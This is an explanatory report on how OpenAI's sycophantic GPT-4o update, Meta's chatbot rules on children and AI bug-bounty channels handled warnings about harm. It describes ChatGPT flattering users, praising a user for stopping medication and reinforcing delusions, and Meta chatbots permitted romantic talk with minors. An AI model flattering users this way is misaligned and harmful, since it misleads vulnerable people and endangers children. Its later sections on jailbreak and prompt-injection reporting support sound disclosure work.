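The safety evaluations raised no alarm because their remit was narrow, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI released the update after its own testers had doubts. People with more authority made that decision, and the company had commercial reasons for it. ChatGPT's success depended partly on how many people used it and paid for it, and HH brought them back more often. OpenAI's managers could also have made the same choice in good faith, because they had evidence that users liked HH and only a few colleagues had found it slightly off.

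Silos may still have affected how seriously OpenAI took the warning. In its list of lessons, the company promised to give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions, and added that this "has always been true for red teaming and high-level safety checks". If so, OpenAI already gave testers' judgments more weight on recognized safety risks than on personality. The same complaint about HH might have stopped the launch if it had come from a red team.

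Georgetown Law points to weaknesses in OpenAI's safety work itself. The Financial Times reported on April 10 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. Five days later, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before release under its framework for severe harms. Despite the timing, neither change has an established link to HH, and a test for mass manipulation might not have caught a chatbot flattering individual users.

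Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes Florida's claim that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its original launch in 2024. That claim is not evidence about who overruled the Model Behavior team a year later.

### A partial withdrawal

OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, mockingly, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's message, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

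The previous version, GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. This decision is clearer evidence of the cost explanation than the launch was, because by then the chief executive had described the problem in public. OpenAI told users at the time that they were getting a version "with more balanced behavior", which was true only by comparison with HH.

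The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. HH was the default model for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these conversations. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. A sycophancy test that blocked only HH would have left the earlier version in use.

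### New release rules and new tests

In a May 2 post, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. The company would also add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a new model first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests fill the gap in OpenAI's evaluations, but whether testers are overruled again depends on whether managers will give up a popular update because a colleague dislikes its tone.

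In August, the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, reported significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. Tests for emotional harm took longer. On October 27, six months after OpenAI withdrew HH, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company's standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies for future models. The later system card for GPT-5.1 confirms that OpenAI included both new subjects in its safety review before release.

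OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scores two versions of ChatGPT's default model on the share of their responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Subject | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 51% | 98% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87% | 93% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 81% | 89% |
| Personal data | 88% | 91% |

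In August, the model did worse on the two new subjects than on any of the 11 that OpenAI was already testing. OpenAI built all these tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so a new test is bound to begin with a low score, while models have had time to improve on the older ones. The gap therefore does not show that the company had neglected whatever it did not measure. The scores are also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary conversations. But they show that a model could improve on sycophancy and still respond badly in many difficult conversations with people showing signs of delusion.

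More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with this work by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice. They agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time, so emotional harm is difficult to measure even for specialists. OpenAI still built a usable test within months once it made the subject a priority.

The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's mental-health initiative that fall, also ran its applications business, Fortune (2025) reported. An executive with that much authority can get safety features built quickly but also has to answer for the product's growth.

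In August 2025 OpenAI also moved its Model Behavior team into Post Training, the larger group that refines models after their initial training, according to TechBriefly (2025). In 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, and Heidecke left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety staff would be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics cited by The Next Web replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. In a case like HH, Chen's argument is strongest before the launch decision, when someone who understands flattery could question the weight given to thumbs-ups, while the critics' argument applies once the model is ready and testers like it.

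### What the lawsuits allege

In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general asked AI companies to separate decisions about model safety from efforts to increase revenue, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

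The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed the same month, calls sycophancy "a design feature". Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack.

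If the states are right, much of the harm came from the product working as OpenAI designed it, not from a silo. OpenAI says the flattery was an unintended result of changes that each seemed useful. So far the lawsuits have added more allegations than evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent assessments of what happened.

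The court cases could still produce records that would settle the main disagreement about the update. Dated messages from the Model Behavior team's Slack channel would show whether the team called the problem sycophancy before April 24, and whether the people who approved the launch had read the warning.

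## Meta's privacy review and its chatbot rules on children

No regulator required OpenAI to test for flattery when it released its flattering update. But Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, must review every new or changed product for privacy risks before launch, under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Meta has since extended that review to other risks, including harm to children, and automated much of it. Several of its departments also approved written rules that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

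### What the FTC order covers

The order comes from a settlement in July 2019. The company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control of their personal data. According to the FTC (2019), the new order lasts 20 years and requires the company to conduct and document a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Only an independent committee of the board can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy program. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the program complies, and a false certification can bring criminal penalties.

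Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the review must assess risks to the "privacy, confidentiality, and Integrity" of users' information. The order defines integrity as protection of data from unauthorized destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta's staff also use the word for work on violent content and false claims, so a product could pass the order's integrity check without anyone examining the content it produces.

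The order treats any product directed to minors as a material risk that needs a fuller written report. For a companion chatbot aimed at 14-year-olds, the report would have to describe:

1. what information the company would collect from the conversations, and how it would use, keep and share it;
2. how it would tell users about this and obtain their consent;
3. the risks to that information;
4. the safeguards against those risks;
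5. any other known safeguards that it decided not to use, and why.

A team could answer all five well, and the order would still not require it to explain how the chatbot should talk to a 14-year-old. This limit is reasonable because the FTC was enforcing promises about data. It becomes a problem only if a company treats the review as its main check on products for children.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that thousands of people were working on privacy projects. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) reported that the first independent assessment of the privacy program still called for a stronger privacy organization that could act as an independent body and set standards.

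### From privacy review to automated risk review

In practice, Meta's reviewers looked at data and also at whether a new feature could harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the American broadcaster NPR. People had carried out almost all of these reviews, and a feature could not go out to billions of users until they approved it.

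Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, according to internal documents obtained by NPR. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met those requirements. People no longer review every project by default, but they still review some, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more advice.

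Current and former employees feared that Meta would miss harms nobody had anticipated. A former executive said that launching more products with less scrutiny and opposition would increase the risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

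Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". Where staff could decide in advance, such as on deleting data, they were writing rules for software to apply. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

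The two accounts therefore agree on most of the mechanism but differ on how much judgment is left to people, which depends largely on the questionnaire. Sherman said the system would refer any issue the automation did not cover to a person. As with other screening forms, however, an issue has to come up in response to a question first, and there may be no question about how a chatbot behaves over months of use.

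Meta cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100. In March 2026, Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) announced that the privacy review was becoming a company-wide "Risk Review" with AI at its core. In most cases, AI does a first pass and experts check it.

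Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices each month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. If people led only a tenth of those reviews, they would have about 180 a month to examine closely. They might do that work better than before, provided the right 180 reached them. Meta says that senior experts make the decisions about new products its existing requirements may not cover, including some AI products, and that it then turns those decisions into requirements for later products.

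Meta's automation of privacy review cannot explain how its companion chatbots first reached children, because Meta released the chatbots in early 2024 and was expanding the automation in April and May 2025. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticized the two together, but its more general objection, that AI reviewers cannot overcome flawed policies, does not depend on the dates. Software that checks products against written requirements will apply flawed requirements too.

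### How the chatbot rules drew their lines

Meta's written rules for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. They defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Reuters revealed the document on August 14, 2025, in a report that Dawn also published as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

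According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The document did not list child safety separately, although child safety policy staff may have been counted as public policy. Because the approvers came from several professions, a single department's narrow outlook is unlikely to explain the approval.

The rules set limits on what a chatbot could say, and some of the distinctions they drew were very fine. The answers they allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", a phrase quoted by Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained the document.

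| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a child | Romantic or sensual conversation; describing the child as attractive | Describing sexual actions in roleplay; describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
| False information about a public figure | An invented medical story with a statement that it is untrue | The same story without that statement |
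| Violent images | A boy punching a girl; an elderly person being punched or kicked | One child impaling another; death or gore |

*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the passage that bans describing sexual actions to a child. Taken together, the rules on children allowed romance but not explicit sex.

After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages had been "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on these conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, had no comment on the examples about race and violence, and declined to share the new version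 of the rules.

Senator Edward Markey's office published a letter accusing Meta of leaving the rules unchanged until Reuters made them public. Reuters reported that Meta changed them after Reuters sent questions but before the article ran. Outsiders prompted the change in both accounts. The company had also had a public warning four months earlier, in April, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages.

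The detail in the rules makes it less likely that the passages were a drafting error. The rules set a separate limit for children under 13 and distinguished romantic talk from descriptions of sexual acts, so whoever wrote them had apparently thought about where to stop. Other parts of the document were similarly specific. It suggested answering one request for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. This detail doesn't show what the approvers read or said, however. People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example, and their signatures can then become the kind of symbolic compliance that Edelman and Waldman described.

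### What Meta's internal messages show

The best evidence about objections inside Meta comes from New Mexico attorney general Raúl Torrez's lawsuit against the company. In January 2026 the court made public a filing that quoted internal emails and messages, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the main ones.

| Date | What the message or summary contains | Whose account it is |
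|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, objects to letting adults create romantic AI characters who are under 18. Antigone Davis, global safety head, agrees that staff should push to block this. | Their own words |
| February 2024 | Zuckerberg thinks Meta should block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and block adults from romance with under-18 characters. | An unnamed employee's |
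| February 20, 2024 | Zuckerberg wants the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", with an emphasis on choice and "non-censorship", and wants adults to be able to have racier conversations. | A meeting summary |
| March 2024 | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Staff are working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. | Two employees' |
| No date given | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worries that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. | Clegg's own words |

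Torrez alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said that even the documents described in the filing showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots for younger users. Those documents include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote.

Stone has a point about the exchange between Sinha and Davis. They wanted to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters, and according to the February message, Zuckerberg did too. If that is accurate, the chief executive did not overrule them on this. Yet the Wall Street Journal found sexualized underage characters on Meta's platforms more than a year later, so the restriction had apparently failed even though both the safety staff and Zuckerberg supported it. Meta may have failed to enforce it, which would fit Stone's later admission.

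There is stronger evidence that staff were overruled on parental controls. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the AI off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision". The employee's account is firsthand evidence that staff asked for a safeguard and did not get it, though it describes Zuckerberg's choice only secondhand.

None of these messages discusses the content rules directly. Reuters does not say when the passages on children were approved, so it is unclear whether Sinha and Davis had already objected to the chatbots when the other departments signed off. A dated version history with the reviewers' comments would help answer that.

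### Changes by late 2026

In January 2026, a few days before the filing became public, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version. This went much further than correcting the rules. It also addressed, at least for teenagers, Clegg's emailed question about whether Meta wanted its products to be known for such conversations at all.

The New Mexico case had a jury trial that ended on March 24 and a trial before a judge in May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. Fortune (2026) describes the case as mainly about the platforms, including misleading statements about safety and designs that enabled child exploitation. The verdict therefore does not establish who was responsible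 for the chatbot rules.

On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and introduce new protections for minors in New Mexico, including restrictions on AI chatbots. The order sets no deadline, and Meta will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Later that month, Meta agreed to settle with a large group of states for $17 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). A separate Texas agreement could bring the total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

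### Why the objections did not prevail

Meta's staff saw the risk and had written it down, both as an objection and as a rule. A narrow remit is a more plausible explanation for the failure, but only for the privacy reviewers, whom the FTC order did not ask to judge romantic conversation. Other Meta employees were responsible for child safety, and they raised the problem. Neither NPR nor Reuters reports whether the companions went through the privacy review or, if they did, what the reviewers concluded.

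The order may also have mattered indirectly, by giving the departments unequal power. Privacy officers at Meta report to an independent committee, and Zuckerberg faces personal penalties for a false statement about the privacy program. The order gave Sinha and Davis no such backing. If a chatbot had mishandled children's data, the company would have had a clear legal reason to stop it. When the warning was that a product "sexualizes minors", other executives could weigh it against their own views of what the product should be. This is an inference from the order and the messages, and no one at Meta has been quoted saying that child safety staff lost for this reason.

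Product goals explain more of what the records contain. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted fewer restrictions, and the AI group's leaders resisted parental controls. By Krieger's account, the way Meta judges its product teams gives them a reason to prefer a quick launch. But the published messages contain no forecast of how many teenagers would use romantic chatbots or how much money the chatbots would bring in. The meeting summary gives a different reason, a belief in choice and free expression. That belief may have been sincere, a convenient defense of a popular product, or both.

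Habits from moderating users' posts could also have played a part. Social media companies employ many people to decide which posts to remove, and these moderators have good reasons to leave up lawful posts they find distasteful. Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, reinforces the distinction between the company and the speaker. A chatbot's words, however, come from the company's own product. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling material is "clearly a different question" from letting a user post it.

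If Meta's legal and policy staff carried their old question over to chatbots, they would have asked which answers were bad enough to forbid rather than what a company should say to a child. The word "non-censorship" in the meeting summary fits this explanation well, because people don't normally call it censorship when a company limits its own product. If the explanation is right, this would be a true case of selective perception. So far, the only evidence for it is the form of the rules and that one word in the summary, and a company that just wanted permissive chatbots could have produced both.

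### Judging one reply or a whole relationship

Content rules of this kind are also limited because they apply to one answer at a time. A rule about a user's friendship with a chatbot would be much harder to write. Single answers are more practical to work with because two contractors can read the same reply and compare their verdicts, and engineers can train a model on thousands of labeled examples.

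Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night for three months and gets 30 replies a night, or about 2,700 in total. All of the replies are warm, none is romantic or sexual, and every one would pass Meta's corrected rules. Meanwhile, the teenager sleeps less and stops seeing friends. A reviewer who sampled 1 percent of the conversation would read about 27 replies, all acceptable. To notice the problem, someone would have to look at the hours of use, the time of night, and how the chatbot responds when the teenager wants to log off.

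Robert Mahari of Stanford, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), describes an AI companion as a partner that users can design to suit their needs and that "has no needs of its own". This fault does not appear in any single chatbot reply. Mahari also worries that lawmakers will focus on keeping children out and leave lonely adults with little protection. Markey's letter cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72 percent of teenagers had used a companion chatbot.

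However, reviewing single replies does not explain the rules that Reuters published. A romantic message to a child is objectionable on its own, as anyone reading the example could have seen, and the approvers accepted it. Sinha and Clegg both discussed the product as a whole, so people at Meta were able to think beyond the individual reply. Reviewing single replies better explains the harms that could continue after Meta deleted the offending passages. When Meta withdrew the companions from teenagers, it dealt with those harms too, at least for a time.

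The New Mexico lawsuit took a broader view of harm for a legal reason. To get around Section 230, the New Mexico Department of Justice sued over how Meta designed and maintained its products rather than over particular posts. Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. Limits on pollution often concern the total amount, since a dose that is harmless once may be harmful if repeated every day. One of the judge's remedies also limits a total, by restricting users under 18 to 90 hours a month on the platforms, or about three hours a day. A reviewer could check that limit without reading any messages, but would need another way to find out whether those three hours were harming a child.

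## Which AI problems can be reported through security channels

A parent, a teacher or an independent researcher may notice harm that a company's own reviewers missed. Technology companies have well-developed channels for hearing from outsiders, but security staff built most of these channels to collect reports of software flaws.

### How outsiders report a software flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can read other customers' messages by changing a number in a web address. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before making it public. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. Some also run a bug bounty, which usually pays only the first person to report each flaw.

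MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government, manages a public catalog of known flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how organizations can use the standard lists of products and weaknesses that developed around CVE to quickly check whether a new flaw affects their systems. MITRE counts a fault as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

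The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst gives the damage to confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$) a value of 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high, then combines them:

$$\text{Impact} = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

The final score also depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw. A flaw that does high damage to all three properties and can be used by anyone on the internet without a password typically scores 9.8. A flaw that damages none of the three scores 0, however easy it is to trigger. When ChatGPT told a user it was proud of them for stopping their medication, no data leaked, changed or became unavailable, so the fault would probably score 0. Version 4.0 added ways to record danger to people, but it still starts from the same three properties.

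### Why model faults are harder to report

This system works well when a researcher can demonstrate a flaw on demand, an engineer can fix it, and both agree that an attacker could use it. Faults in AI models often don't meet all these conditions. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some spam. A report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of such reports may only lead the developer to add some training data. A method for getting any email past the filter is much closer to an ordinary vulnerability.

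Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that when Google's staff can't reproduce a fault, they may not know whether the report is wrong, their test is wrong, or the fault happens about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a reviewer who tries 20 times has an 18 percent chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance. A popular chatbot could still produce it thousands of times a day.

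Bias takes even more evidence to show. One wrong answer would not prove that the invented county's chatbot serves dialect speakers worse. If the chatbot answered 90 percent of questions correctly in the standard language and 70 percent in the dialect, a tester would need about 60 questions in each for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The questions would also have to be a fair sample. Cattell and colleagues worry that an unfair sample can discredit a good system, and that a company can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check.

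Fixing an AI problem may require retraining the model or redefining its purpose, which takes longer than correcting a line of code. Users often can't see which version of a model they are using, so someone who reports a problem may be unable to tell whether the company fixed it.

### What four companies pay for

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Several companies now pay outsiders for finding some of these flaws.

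Google's current program dates from October 2025, when SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* described its terms. OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, alongside its existing security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft last revised the rules of its *Copilot Bounty Program* on April 7. Anthropic's current rules date from May 7, when it closed an older disclosure program and moved that program's reports to its bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

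| Company | Pays for | Normally excludes | Where excluded reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse in AI products | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and other content issues | Feedback tools inside the product |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Security flaws rated moderate or worse, at $250 to $30,000 | Content issues, including bias and encouragement of self-harm | The same portal, under "AI derived harm" |
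| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls; some other user harms, case by case | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | A form for reporting content; private bounties for some jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers | A separate email address; a private bounty for some jailbreaks |

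Accounts of Google's program differ on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model reads. SecurityWeek lists it as excluded, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 12 reporting systems and proposes a new one, found that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack. Google asks people to keep reporting content problems "via in-product feedback", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

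Microsoft pays only for reports of flaws whose severity it rates as moderate, important or critical. It rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another Copilot user's data without that user clicking anything. Microsoft's severity guide also lists self-harm, hate speech, unfairness and swearing, but gives them no rating, so reports of them cannot qualify for payment. Staff may still treat encouragement of suicide as more urgent than swearing, although the published scale does not require this.

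The guide's definition of unfairness includes worse service for a demographic group, which could cover the county chatbot's failure to handle dialect. The guide covers false information only if someone created it to deceive or manipulate the public, so the chatbot's unintended errors about housing support would not count. In separate rules for its workplace Copilot, Microsoft lists inaccurate content among the issues that typically earn no reward.

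OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to covering harm that involves no attacker. A researcher may earn a reward for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI could fix its flattering GPT-4o update by withdrawing it, although an outsider might not have known that. Emotional dependence that grows over months has no equivalent remedy. In the bounty's main category, a researcher must be able to reproduce the hijacking of an agent at least half the time, which also favors faults that behave like software bugs.

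OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, and Microsoft takes safety and security reports through one portal, so reporters don't have to know how either company divides its work. Anthropic asks reporters to choose between the bounty and the email address. It promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, but its rules give no response time for emails about model behavior.

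### Jailbreaks do not fit the silo explanation

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies, and only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Some of those policies listed particular problems as included or excluded.

| Problem | Times included | Times excluded |
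|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False answers | 1 | 6 |

Security staff's training only partly explains which AI problems their departments accept. It fits the fact that stolen data ranks near the top for acceptance and false answers near the bottom. But companies excluded jailbreaks more consistently than harmful output, even though a jailbreak is an attack by a hostile user, which security staff know how to think about.

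Companies also pay well for the jailbreaks that worry them most. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, that defeats its biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a similar find. Both amounts exceed the top of Microsoft's usual range for Copilot. How much harm a jailbreak could do evidently matters, as does the profession of whoever reads the report.

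These biology programs are private, and Anthropic requires participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Participants need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. People outside the programs can use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which also focuses on universal jailbreaks for biological threats.

Piao and colleagues also linked 320 publicly reported incidents to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 percent of these incidents, yet only 5 percent of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. This contrast exaggerates how often companies deliberately exclude these harms, since most of the 264 companies had no rules on AI at all. The incident database also relies heavily on news coverage, and reporters are more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a security flaw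 that a company quietly fixed.

### The case for keeping content reports separate

Brown and Jaycox defend Google's exclusion of jailbreaks on practical grounds. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it. Two jailbreaks may differ by only a few words, which makes it hard to decide who found one first. There may also be an infinite number of them, so paying for each would not necessarily make the model much safer. Instead, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

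Other companies in Piao and colleagues' sample of policies gave similar reasons for their exclusions. Eight pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said outsiders' results could not be reproduced. OpenAI argued that the problems it excluded often need "significant research and a broader approach".

A separate channel can also have better-qualified readers. A clinician is a better judge of dangerous medical advice than a network engineer. A separate channel can also protect the security team's attention, since a team that had to assess every complaint about a false answer might be slow to notice a serious break-in. In 2023 Google excluded copyright complaints from its AI bounty because it already had a dedicated channel for them. Microsoft's security portal cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to other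 reporting tools. Longpre and colleagues note that even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The point about a user's own session assumes that the user is the attacker, so it is much weaker outside jailbreaks. When a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, that person is harmed in their own session. Specialist readers help only if they receive the reports and have enough authority to change the product.

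### Proposals for a wider system

Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which replaces the security definition of a vulnerability with a broader one. A flaw is any unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer states both in an extended model card, a public document about what the model is for and what its known limits are. A report then goes through these steps:

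1. The reporter submits inputs, the model's outputs, and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks whether the evidence supports the claim. It can ask for more data or reject an unfair sample.
3. The developer decides whether the behavior falls within the card's scope and violates its stated intent.
4. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the reporter cannot see.

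Under these rules, a biased picture would be a reportable flaw if the developer promised images "free of demographic bias" in the model card. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users could also have qualified if the company had put its Model Spec's ban on sycophancy in the card. A weakness of these rules is that a developer can avoid reports by promising little. Cattell and colleagues describe one Mistral model's card as too sparse for the process. As a partial remedy, they propose expanding the scope to include any use that becomes common enough, even if the developer never planned for it.

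A fault can also affect several companies' models at once. Longpre and co-authors argued in 2025 that reporting systems were hard to use and did not work together, and their newer survey found the same problem. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, which works only if they can tell which company's part of Copilot failed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a common report template, legal protection for good-faith testers, and coordination centers where a developer could subscribe to reports about its own models.

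FLARE-AI, a reporting form built by Longpre and colleagues, accepts any AI flaw, with or without an attacker, and has only six required fields. Near the start, reporters say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering "no" on bad intent changes the later questions but does not end the report. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form directs reporters to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise, they can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases.

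### What companies have adopted, and whether it works

Organizers tested coordinated flaw disclosure at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, using model cards, statistical reports and an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues say the pilot showed structured outside testing was feasible at scale. Their assessment is not independent, since Avijit Ghosh helped write both the original proposal and the FLARE-AI paper. The conference lasted only a few days, so the pilot could not show whether a company would keep accepting a panel's decisions against it.

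The four companies' newer bounties have adopted parts of the wider proposals, mainly by paying for reports of selected safety problems. The companies have made less progress on having independent parties judge reports. Anthropic and Microsoft reserve "sole discretion" over whether a report qualifies, although HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, offers mediation. Several organizations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

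The evidence for the narrower channels is better. Research on ordinary software has found that outside disclosure leads companies to release fixes sooner. Google's bounty for generative AI received more than 140 reports in its first year, and about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to Google's other bounties. This suggests that companies can manage AI reports when they choose carefully which kinds to accept, but it gives little evidence about the kinds Google turned away.

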